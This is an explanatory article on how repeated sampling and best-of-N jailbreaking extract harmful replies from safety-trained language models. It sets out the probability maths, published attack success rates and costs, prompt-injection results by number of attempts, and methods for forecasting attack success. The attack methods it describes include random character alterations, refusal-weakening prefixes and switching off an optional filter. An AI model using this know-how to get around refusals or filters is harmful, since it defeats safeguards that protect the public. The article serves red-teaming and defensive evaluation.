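# Repeated sampling and search as a way to extract harmful outputs from closed AI models

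## Why a model that refuses once may still answer

Developers train the language models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to answer questions but decline dangerous ones, such as a request for help with a weapon. This training makes a refusal very likely but seldom certain, because the model draws each reply partly at random, and the same request can bring a refusal one time and an answer another. In repeated sampling, a person submits one harmful request many times and keeps an answer. Search methods need fewer attempts because they use earlier replies to guide later ones.

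The technique matters most for closed models, whose providers keep the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) secret. Outsiders have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs through the provider's interface and read the outputs. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, and so has less need to sample.

### From tokens to whole replies

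A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token a probability of coming next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with smaller probabilities for "your" and "that". The program running the model picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next one. If it picked "all", the next token is "the" with probability 0.77. The program repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

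The probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of the probabilities at each step, so "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, picture the possible replies to a request as a tree. Each branch is a choice of token, each leaf is a complete reply, and a reply's probability is the product of the probabilities along the path to its leaf. With a vocabulary of V tokens and replies of L tokens, there are on the order of V^L leaves, too many to list. But the request and the model determine a probability for each one, and a sample is one reply drawn from that distribution.

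Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. The model first produces a raw score z for each token. The program divides each score by the temperature T, takes the exponential and scales the results to add up to one:

P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a reply can begin with only one of two tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that does not, and the refusal token scores 5 points higher. At a temperature of 1, the other token has a probability of 0.67%. Halving the temperature cuts this to 0.0045%, and doubling it raises it to 7.6%. An exponential is never zero, so under this formula every reply keeps some probability. However, many samplers then discard the least likely tokens at each step, which gives some replies a probability of exactly zero.

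Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial interfaces still return varying replies to identical requests at a temperature of zero, even though the program always takes the top-scoring token at that setting. The main cause, according to the passage that Willison (2025) quotes from it, is that providers process requests in batches whose size changes from moment to moment with server load.

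Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much this randomness affects refusals. He put 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models with public weights, at four temperatures and with five random seeds each. A program labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests changed label at least once in the 20 runs. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did, though some of those changes came from the labelling program. Higher temperatures made the labels less stable but did not make the models more compliant. Full answers were rarest at the highest temperature, possibly because the text became less coherent. The overall range is also less informative about dangerous requests than it seems, because stability varied by subject. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable, with 89% falling below Larsen's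 threshold for stability, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did.

### What refusal training changes

Developers start with a base model, which has learned from a vast body of text and will continue almost any of it. They then train it on examples of good replies, including refusals, and usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies, a scoring system rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the effect as a redistribution of probability over things the model could already do. Training moves probability from the harmful branches of the tree to the refusing ones without removing the harmful branches.

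A trained model may still give harmful replies partly because reinforcement learning runs out of bad examples. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that an update directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only if the model generates that reply during training, which happens less often as the model improves. They showed the effect with a very small model, one prompt and replies of at most two tokens, which let them calculate the total probability of replies containing a listed word (mostly swear words). Standard reinforcement learning cut that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. It kept falling when they deliberately sought out bad replies to train on, so the remaining probability depends partly on the training method. These results may not carry over to deployed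 assistants, which write much longer replies.

Another part of the explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained models from the Llama 2 and Gemma families with their base models on harmful text. The token probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. In a further test, the base version of Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers forced its replies to open with a short phrase of refusal. This suggests that training can get most of its visible benefit by changing only the opening. But a randomly sampled reply can start without the usual refusal, and the rest of it then comes from probabilities that training has barely changed.

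Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical reason why safety training mostly affects the opening of a reply. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, even a base model is very likely to continue it as one, and training changes a model little on tokens it already predicts with confidence. Their proof assumes near-certain prediction. In the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities rose after the opening but stayed well short of certainty, so the argument probably holds only as a tendency.

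It is less clear how well this describes current models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats it as a known property of them, but cites the 2024 work by Qi and colleagues for it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, more cautiously finds the evidence compatible with the idea "in selected models and settings". Outsiders cannot make the token-by-token comparison on a closed model. But repeated sampling needs only some probability left on harmful replies, regardless of which part of the reply the training affected.

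### Putting a number on the remainder

Measuring that probability requires a judge, a person or program that labels each output as harmful or not. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability, written p here, as the chance that one sampled output to a given input shows the behaviour in question. On the tree, p is the total probability of the leaves that the judge labels harmful.

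The probability p of a harmful reply is specific to the exact input, model, sampler settings and judge, and changing any of these can change p a great deal. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that ordinary rewording could shift p by several orders of magnitude. Where a provider runs a filter on top of the model, the p that matters to an attacker is the chance that the model produces a harmful reply and the filter fails to block it.

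Nazeri and colleagues expect p to be small after safety training but "rarely exactly zero", and *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in every model tested when prompts were repeated. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) repeated unchanged requests to an older open model, at the default temperature of a common software package, and got replies that a judge counted as harmful. They suggest that safety training gives "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion", but present this as a hypothesis because some of the extra successes may be incoherent text that the judge wrongly counted as harmful. Their experiment also cannot show that p is above zero for every request.

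### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose an attacker sends the same input N times, each time in a new conversation, and p stays the same throughout. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and so

P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Let m be the average number of attempts needed for a first success, and p the probability that any one attempt succeeds. The first attempt fails with probability 1 − p, which leaves the attacker where they started, with an average of m attempts still to go. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p.

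Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering a certain harmful request each time it is asked. A tester who asks once will see a refusal 99.99% of the time. An attacker who asks 1,000 times has a 9.5% chance of getting at least one answer, and one who asks 10,000 times has a 63% chance. Attackers who keep asking until the model answers would need 10,000 attempts on average, but half would succeed within about 6,900, and one in a hundred would still have no answer after 46,000.

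| Elicitation probability p | Average wait | Chance after 100 attempts | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |

The 63% recurs in the table because, for small p, the chance of at least one success in 1/p attempts is close to 1 − 1/e. If a defender reduces p a hundredfold, the attacker needs a hundred times as many attempts on average to succeed. This may make the attack impractical but does not rule it out.

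The formula may not describe an attacker who adapts each attempt to the last, as Nguyen and colleagues note. It also fails if the provider updates the model, changes a filter or closes the account partway through. It applies to a single request, while published tests usually cover a few hundred. For those tests, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, the share of harmful requests answered at least once in N attempts. ASR@1 is the ordinary single-try score. If every request had the same p, the formula would give the expected ASR@N, but requests differ widely in difficulty, so the curve of ASR@N against N has a different shape.

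### What the attacker has and what the defender can change

The attacker in this setting wants a harmful answer from a closed model and has only an ordinary customer's access, without stolen weights or help from inside the company. They can try repeatedly, get feedback and exercise some control over the sampler.

N in the formula is the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues point out that attackers can automate thousands of attempts in parallel, so the practical constraints are money, accounts and how much the provider will tolerate. A provider can tighten all of these with prices, rate limits and identity checks. It also sees every failed attempt, and thousands of near-identical harmful requests are easy to notice when reviewing a user's history rather than single messages.

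Attackers need feedback to recognise a success. They also need a way to judge the replies, which can be an obstacle for some requests because a person who cannot tell correct technical instructions from plausible nonsense may stop at the wrong reply. Feedback also guides the search, since a reply that came close to an answer shows where to try next. The provider can reduce this feedback by revealing less about what it blocked and why.

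Some interfaces let users set the temperature, write the opening of the model's reply (prefill) or read the probabilities the model gave to its tokens (log probabilities). Each of these features is useful to legitimate developers, and a provider can restrict or withdraw any of them. The provider can also use training and filters to lower p, the probability that a single attempt produces a harmful output.

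### Failures nobody was looking for

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary use, where no one is attacking anything. Jones and colleagues define the aggregate risk of n requests, each sent once and each with its own elicitation probability, as

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models process billions a day. If every request had a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, a test with 1,000 requests would find nothing 99.9% of the time, but a billion requests would produce about 1,000 harmful replies. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues confuse the expected number of failures with the chance of at least one. With a million requests at the same rate, the expected number is one, but the chance of seeing any is 63%.

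An attacker directs many attempts at one goal, can choose the wording most likely to work, and keeps only the successful reply. Accidental failures are spread across many users, most of whom did not want a harmful reply and may not act on it. Message limits on each account can stop an attacker who needs 10,000 attempts, but they do little about accidents, because an accident can happen on a user's first message.

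## Asking repeatedly and keeping the output that succeeds

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to exploit a small chance of eliciting a harmful output. The attacker repeats the request until the judge accepts a reply, then keeps that reply.

### What the procedure keeps

Suppose someone asks a model to name a fruit and wants an unusual one. The model answers "apple" with probability 0.60, "banana" 0.30, "quince" 0.06 and "medlar" 0.04. The judge accepts only quince and medlar, so each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.10. The first attempt gives a quince with probability 0.06. The second attempt happens only if the first fails, so it adds 0.9 × 0.06, the third adds 0.9² × 0.06, and so on. The total is 0.06/0.10, so the person ends up with a quince 60% of the time and a medlar 40%, the same 3-to-2 ratio as in the model's original answers.

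The sum works the same way for any reply y that the judge accepts:

P(kept reply is y) = P(y) + (1 − p)P(y) + (1 − p)²P(y) + … = P(y) / p

P(y)/p is the probability of y given that the judge accepts the reply. So when the judge accepts only harmful replies, the kept reply is a sample from the model's own distribution, conditioned on harm. Angell and colleagues identify this as the ideal distribution for a tester to sample from when estimating p, but note that sampling from it directly is generally infeasible. Rejection sampling does so indirectly, by drawing replies until the judge accepts one, which takes 1/p attempts on average.

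The attacker receives the kind of answer the model gives when it complies, with its usual fluency and knowledge. Selection cannot supply facts that the model lacks. If most replies that pass the test are vague, the attacker will probably get a vague one. Requiring detail makes the test stricter and lowers p, the chance that a reply passes.

Best-of-N fixes the number of attempts in advance and keeps the highest-scoring reply. Developers use it to improve ordinary answers, and *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a simple and popular alternative to further training. With a pass-or-fail score, it returns a success unless all N attempts fail, and those successes have the same distribution as successes from single attempts. With a graded score, an attacker can keep sampling after the first success and pick the most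 detailed answer in the batch.

### The cost in information

The usual measure of how far selection moves a model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an original distribution P and a new distribution Q, it is

D(Q‖P) = Σ_y Q(y) log [Q(y) / P(y)]

The divergence is the average, over replies drawn from Q, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each reply has become. Conditioning on an event of probability p makes every accepted reply 1/p times more likely, so the divergence is log(1/p). With natural logarithms, this is 2.3 for the unusual fruit and 9.2 (13.3 bits) for a harmful reply with p = 0.0001. Each halving of p adds one bit and doubles the average number of attempts, so the average number of attempts grows exponentially with the divergence.

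For best-of-N, the divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 8.2 for 10,000 attempts. Earlier papers had treated this expression as the exact value, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derived the same bound by a different method. In one of Beirami and colleagues' examples, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 is the preferred answer. The expression grows without limit as N increases, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2.

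That limit is log(1/p) for p = 1/2, and the same reasoning applies to any pass-or-fail test. Once nearly every batch contains a success, further attempts barely change the divergence. The divergence is smaller when more batches fail. With p = 0.0001 and N = 10,000, 37% of batches contain no success, and the divergence is about 5.2.

The logarithm makes it easy to compare repetition with other methods. If an attacker finds a wording that raises p from 0.0001 to 0.01, the information still needed, −ln p, falls by half, from 9.2 to 4.6 nats, and the average number of attempts falls by 99%, from 10,000 to 100.

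### Ten thousand repeats of the same request

Angell and colleagues measured the effect of repeating harmful requests without changing the wording. They gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, to five safety-trained models with public weights. For each request, they sampled 10,000 replies at a temperature of 1. They also generated one reply at a temperature of zero, as many safety tests do. A judge program scored the replies from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of at least 0.75 as harmful.

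| Model | Requests answered in the single reply | Requests answered at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful reply to one request when sampled once per request, and to 56 when sampled 10,000 times. It never gave a harmful reply to the other 257. For any one of those, 10,000 failures in a row suggest that p, the chance that a single reply is harmful, is below about 0.0003, but they cannot show that it is zero. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied after one reply per request but were ten percentage points apart after 10,000.

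Part of the increase comes from the change in temperature, since the single reply was generated without deliberate randomness. Some of it may also be judge error, because the judge had 10,000 chances to raise a false alarm. Still, the result fits the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which Llama 2 answered half of 50 unchanged requests at least once in 100 attempts. All of these models are much smaller than the leading closed ones.

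### Varying the request between attempts

The best-known test of repeated sampling on closed models is *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024), though newer models have since replaced all the ones it covered. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safety training. The researchers took 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set and made small random changes to the characters before each attempt, leaving the text readable. They sent each altered request once, had GPT-4o judge the reply, and continued until a success or 10,000 attempts. People then checked every reply GPT-4o flagged. A reply counted as a success if it contained relevant information, even if incomplete.

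Asked once in plain wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro none. The results for varied wording were very different:

| Model | Answered within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 | Within 10,000 | Cost of the 10,000-attempt run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | $321 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | $1,311 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | $866 |
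| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | $3,428 |

The first attempts got the most answers per dollar. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts cost about $9 and got answers to half the requests, while continuing to 10,000 cost over $850 more and added 39 percentage points. Hughes and colleagues fitted these curves with a power law, a formula in which returns diminish but never reach zero. The costs cover calls to the model and the judge at 2024 prices. For the cheapest models, the judge made up 95% of the bill, so an attacker with a cheaper judge could have spent much less, but the figures leave out the cost of any accounts an attacker might lose. The researchers also switched off an optional safety filter on the Gemini models, reasoning that an attacker would do the same.

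The method also worked when the researchers put the request in an image or a recording and varied its appearance or sound, though images were less effective than text. After 7,200 attempts, GPT-4o answered 56% of the requests in images, compared with 87% in text. A version of GPT-4o that takes speech answered about 71%. Cygnet, a commercial system with extra defences, at first answered only 5% of text requests. That rose to 67% after the researchers rewrote the general instructions that accompany each request. In most of those cases, the defence cut the reply short after some harmful content had appeared.

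Requests that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts each needed, the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. They found no clear relationship between the subject of a request and the alterations that worked on it.

Repeated sampling also worked against o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the success rate was 69.2% after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o-mini.

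### Why varied requests work better than repeated ones

Repeating a request uses only output randomness, the chance involved in drawing a reply. Changing the request adds input randomness, because each version has its own p. To measure the effect of ordinary rewording, Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 requests in 25 ways. For one request to Phi-4, they estimated p at 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand for the most effective rewording. That rewording would have needed about 670 attempts on average to succeed, while the original would never have succeeded in practice.

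An attacker does not know in advance which version is the good one, but varying the request at random reduces the cost of not knowing. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, puts both kinds of randomness into one formula. If an attacker tries N versions of a request and draws M replies to each, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − [average over versions of (1 − p_version)^M]^N

Suppose one version in 100 has p = 0.1, the rest have p = 0, and an attacker can make 1,000 attempts. Using them all on one randomly chosen version succeeds 1% of the time. Trying 100 versions ten times each succeeds 48% of the time, and trying 1,000 versions once each succeeds 63% of the time. In general, for a given number of attempts, trying a new random version each time does at least as well on average as repeating one random version, because repeats are wasted if that version has a low p.

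However, the original wording is not a randomly chosen version, so it could work better or worse than the average alteration. It did clearly worse in Hughes and colleagues' experiments, where 500 attempts with altered versions at a temperature of 1 got answers to between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as repeating the original 500 times, depending on the model. One plausible reason is that safety training covers plainly worded requests more thoroughly than garbled ones.

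Hughes and colleagues also reduced the temperature to zero, which removes almost all output randomness. At that setting, repeating an unchanged request 500 times gained almost nothing on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, but varying the request still worked. The share of requests answered after 10,000 varied attempts was only 0.7 percentage points lower than at a temperature of 1 for Claude 3 Opus, and 27.7 points lower for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model most affected. On most of these models, then, the attack could work almost entirely through variation in the input.

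Sampling more replies also helps when finding a good new prompt takes a lot of computing. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that put most of their computing into improving a prompt and then usually test it with a single reply. They examined how to divide the computing between improving the prompt and drawing more replies. On four models with public weights, shifting some of it to extra replies raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points, or cut the computing needed for the same success rate by up to a factor of 100. They also found that many methods for improving prompts had little effect on how harmful the replies were. Some of the gain comes from the weak baseline, since a single reply with no randomness makes poor use of any prompt.

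Biroli's results suggest that the first few repeats of an input are about as useful as the same number of new inputs, but later repeats are less useful. He fitted his formula to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 100 versions of each request and 300 replies to each version. Repeats became less useful after about two to 15, depending on the model. He made most of the versions by adding noise inside the model, which an outsider cannot do to a closed model. A smaller test with altered characters showed the same structure. He did not test leading closed models, partly because he lacked the computing power and partly because their terms of service forbid it.

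Attackers can also combine repetition with techniques that raise each attempt's chance of success. Hughes and colleagues placed a long prefix designed to weaken refusals before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prefix alone got answers to only 6.3% of the requests, but combining it with random variation cut the number of attempts needed to match the earlier result by a factor of about 28. A technique that looks weak in a single-attempt test can therefore still be useful to an attacker who repeats it.

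### Why a successful input often fails the second time

Hughes and colleagues took inputs that had produced a harmful reply and sent each one 100 more times. In their introduction, they report that an average of about 20% of these repeats produced a harmful reply again. In their detailed results at a temperature of 1, the rate is 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio, and the text rates range from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They conclude that the attack exploits randomness rather than finding wording that reliably unlocks the model.

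This is true of most individual inputs, but the repeat rates also show how much the inputs differ. More than half of the successes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet took over 50 attempts. If every version of those requests had been equally likely to work, p would probably have been a few per cent at most, and so would the repeat rate. The average repeat rate was 46%, so many of the successful versions were far more likely to work than the typical one. Selection should have this effect, because versions with a high p are more likely to be the ones that succeed. In the example with 1,000 attempts, a random version works 0.1% of the time, but a version that has worked once works again 10% of the time.

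At a temperature of zero, inputs that had succeeded before tended to work either nearly every time or hardly ever. Those that stopped working had presumably succeeded because commercial systems still vary slightly at that setting, or because the original run used a higher temperature.

A low repeat rate is a minor inconvenience for an attacker, who needs only one success to get an answer. An input that works 20% of the time takes five attempts on average to work again. The low rate is a bigger problem for a provider checking a reported jailbreak. A tester who tries that input once will see a refusal four times out of five and may conclude that the report was wrong or that a fix has worked. Even with ten tries, the model would refuse every time in 11% of tests. Blocking that exact input would not help much, since the attacker found it by chance and can find others the same way.

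### Closed models since 2025

No published study reports ASR@N for harmful requests to the leading closed models of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The clearest recent curve is for GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025. Feng and colleagues tested it with random text changes and with ADV-LLM, a program trained to write text that defeats refusals. ADV-LLM did better on the first attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by the 15th. Promptfoo's *Best-of-N Risk Amplification*, which summarizes the study, reports that after 1,000 attempts the random changes had produced answers to 92.6% of the requests and ADV-LLM to 75.2%. GPT-4.1-mini was therefore no more resistant to simple variation than the models of 2024.

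The results for Claude Sonnet 4, also from 2025, depended much more on the attack. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), one attack that adapts its input succeeded on 11.9% of requests in a single attempt and 44% within its full query budget. Three other attacks started between 1% and 4% and never exceeded 5%. Extra attempts appear to add little when the model reliably refuses the inputs an attack produces.

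*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers about 50,000 attempts on each model using fixed methods of disguising a request. Its judges confirmed 80 harmful replies from Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17% of attempts) and 17 from Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). These low rates are averages over attempts, not requests. The 17 successes could all come from one or two easy requests or from 17 different ones, and an attacker with thousands of attempts could get harmful replies to many more requests in the second case. Persuasive wording, tried once with no feedback, had much higher success rates of 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5.

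*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports searches for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as jailbreaks that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. The searches found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that the last two lack easily found, reliable weaknesses, but it is little evidence about repeated sampling, which needs only inputs that work occasionally.

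More success rates by number of attempts are available for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user. The attacker's goal is different, but repeated attempts raise the chance of success in the same way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection results for several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI, Google and Meta did not.

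The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an assistant running on the same model and tried to make it reveal a secret. All 6,000 attempts failed. If those attempts were typical of what an attacker would send, the chance of success per email was probably below 0.05%, but a persistent attacker with a better method could still have a much higher chance.

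## How success grows with the number of attempts

If a request has elicitation probability p, the probability that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially with N. ASR@N, the share of requests in a test set that the model answers within N attempts, rises much more slowly because some requests are far harder than others.

### Why the hardest requests set the pace

Suppose a test set has four requests, with p equal to 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The table shows the chance of at least one answer for each request, and the average across all four.

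| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | ASR@N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 68% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 91% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Each request goes from usually refused to almost always answered over a fairly short range of N, the number of attempts, but that range is very different for different requests. Between 10 and 10,000 attempts, every tenfold increase adds about 25 percentage points to the average success rate. After N attempts, the requests still unanswered are mostly those whose chance of success per attempt, p, is below 1/N, so the curve at large N depends almost entirely on how many very hard requests the test set contains. Past 10,000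 attempts, almost all of the unanswered share comes from the hardest request, so that share then falls exponentially, as it does for a single request.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this reasoning to explain a pattern that researchers had found in both mathematics problems and jailbreaking. The negative logarithm of the average success rate followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplied it by the same factor. When success is high, this quantity nearly equals the share of requests still unanswered (at 95% success, it is 0.051). On each individual problem, however, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as it must under the simple formula.

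The two facts are compatible if enough problems have a success probability close to zero. The average follows a power law when the share of problems with p below a small value x is proportional to a power of x. Schaeffer and colleagues found roughly this shape in data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B was an exception, with no such tail of very hard requests and an average that did not follow a power law. The pattern therefore depends on the model and the test set.

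### The Beta distribution and its power law

Feng and colleagues turned this into a forecasting formula by assuming that the values of p across requests follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with density

f(p) = p^(α − 1) (1 − p)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability one. The average p is α/(α + β). A smaller α puts more requests close to p = 0, and a larger β leaves fewer close to p = 1.

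The unanswered share after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution:

1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

The ratio is easier to understand one attempt at a time. Each failure is evidence that a request is hard. By Bayes' rule, the requests still unanswered after j failures again follow a Beta distribution, with β + j in place of β. The next attempt on one of them succeeds with probability α/(α + β + j) on average, and fails with probability (β + j)/(α + β + j). Multiplying the failure probabilities gives

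1 − ASR@N = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

For large j, each factor is close to 1 − α/j. The logarithm of the product is then roughly −α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N), and that sum grows like the logarithm of N. So for large N

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations. With these values, the average p is 9.1%, but the median is about 3.8%, and about 12% of requests have p below 0.001. The next table compares this distribution with a test set in which every request has p = 9.1%.

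| Attempts | ASR@N, difficulty varies | ASR@N, every p = 9.1% | Chance that the next attempt answers a remaining request, difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% | 0.38% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.99% | 0.040% |
| 10,000 | 96% | over 99.99% | 0.0040% |

Both test sets give the same score when a tester tries each request once. After 100 attempts per request, about a quarter of the requests in the varied set are still unanswered, compared with about one in 14,000 in the uniform set. In the varied set, each further tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40% of the remaining requests unanswered (10^(−0.4) ≈ 0.40). Getting answers to 95% of that set takes about 6,600 attempts per request, and getting answers to 99% takes about 370,000.

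A larger α means that the unanswered share falls faster. Feng and colleagues write in one passage that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but their formula and data contradict this. Random text changes eventually overtook ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini because their α was larger. Under one of the two judges, the fitted α was 0.37 for the text changes and 0.16 for ADV-LLM. The fitted success rate starts at about 15% for the text changes and 27% for ADV-LLM, and the curves cross after about nine attempts.

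The formula implies that every request eventually gets an answer, since a Beta distribution puts no requests at exactly p = 0. Feng and colleagues also give a version for test sets in which a fraction π of the requests can never succeed, for example because a filter always blocks them. ASR@N then levels off at 1 − π. Some of the requests that Olmo-3-7B refused 10,000 times in a row could be of this kind.

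### Forecasting a large attack from a small test

The practical use of such a law is to avoid running the full attack. Feng and colleagues estimate α from the number of successes on each request in a small test of n attempts, then extend the measured result:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

In the worked example, 26% of requests are unanswered after 100 attempts. Multiplying by 0.40 gives a forecast of 10.5% unanswered after 1,000, close to the exact figure of 10.6%.

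The test on real models used 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests for every combination of three attacks and two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, with replies scored by two judges. The Beta method then predicted ASR@1000 from only 100 attempts per request. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that estimates each request's p separately and applies the single-request formula. The baseline does badly because it sets p to zero for any request with no successes in 100 attempts, which amounts to predicting that the request will never be answered. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the true ASR@1000 was 92.6%, while the baseline predicted 77.2% and the Beta method predicted 89.4%.

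These forecasts need a tenth as many attempts as measuring ASR@1000 directly. Even with 50 attempts per request, the average error was only 2.3 points. The number of different requests also matters, since a small set may contain few of the hard ones that determine the curve. With 100 attempts each, cutting the set from 159 requests to 40 raised the error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

However, a tenfold extrapolation is a modest test. The Beta distribution passed a statistical check of fit in nine of the 12 cases. The other three tended to have more requests that almost always or almost never succeeded than the distribution predicts. The forecasts were too low in nine cases and too high in two, so a provider relying on them would tend to underestimate the attack. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this bias but do not explain it.

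Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, examined why the more common method, fitting a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes, often fails. The points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. A small test may also stop before the final power law applies. Suppose the share of requests still unanswered after N attempts is 0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.1. Between one and ten attempts the first term is larger, and a straight line through the values at those two points gives a forecast of 0.08% unanswered after 10,000 attempts. The true share is 4%, almost all of it from the second term.

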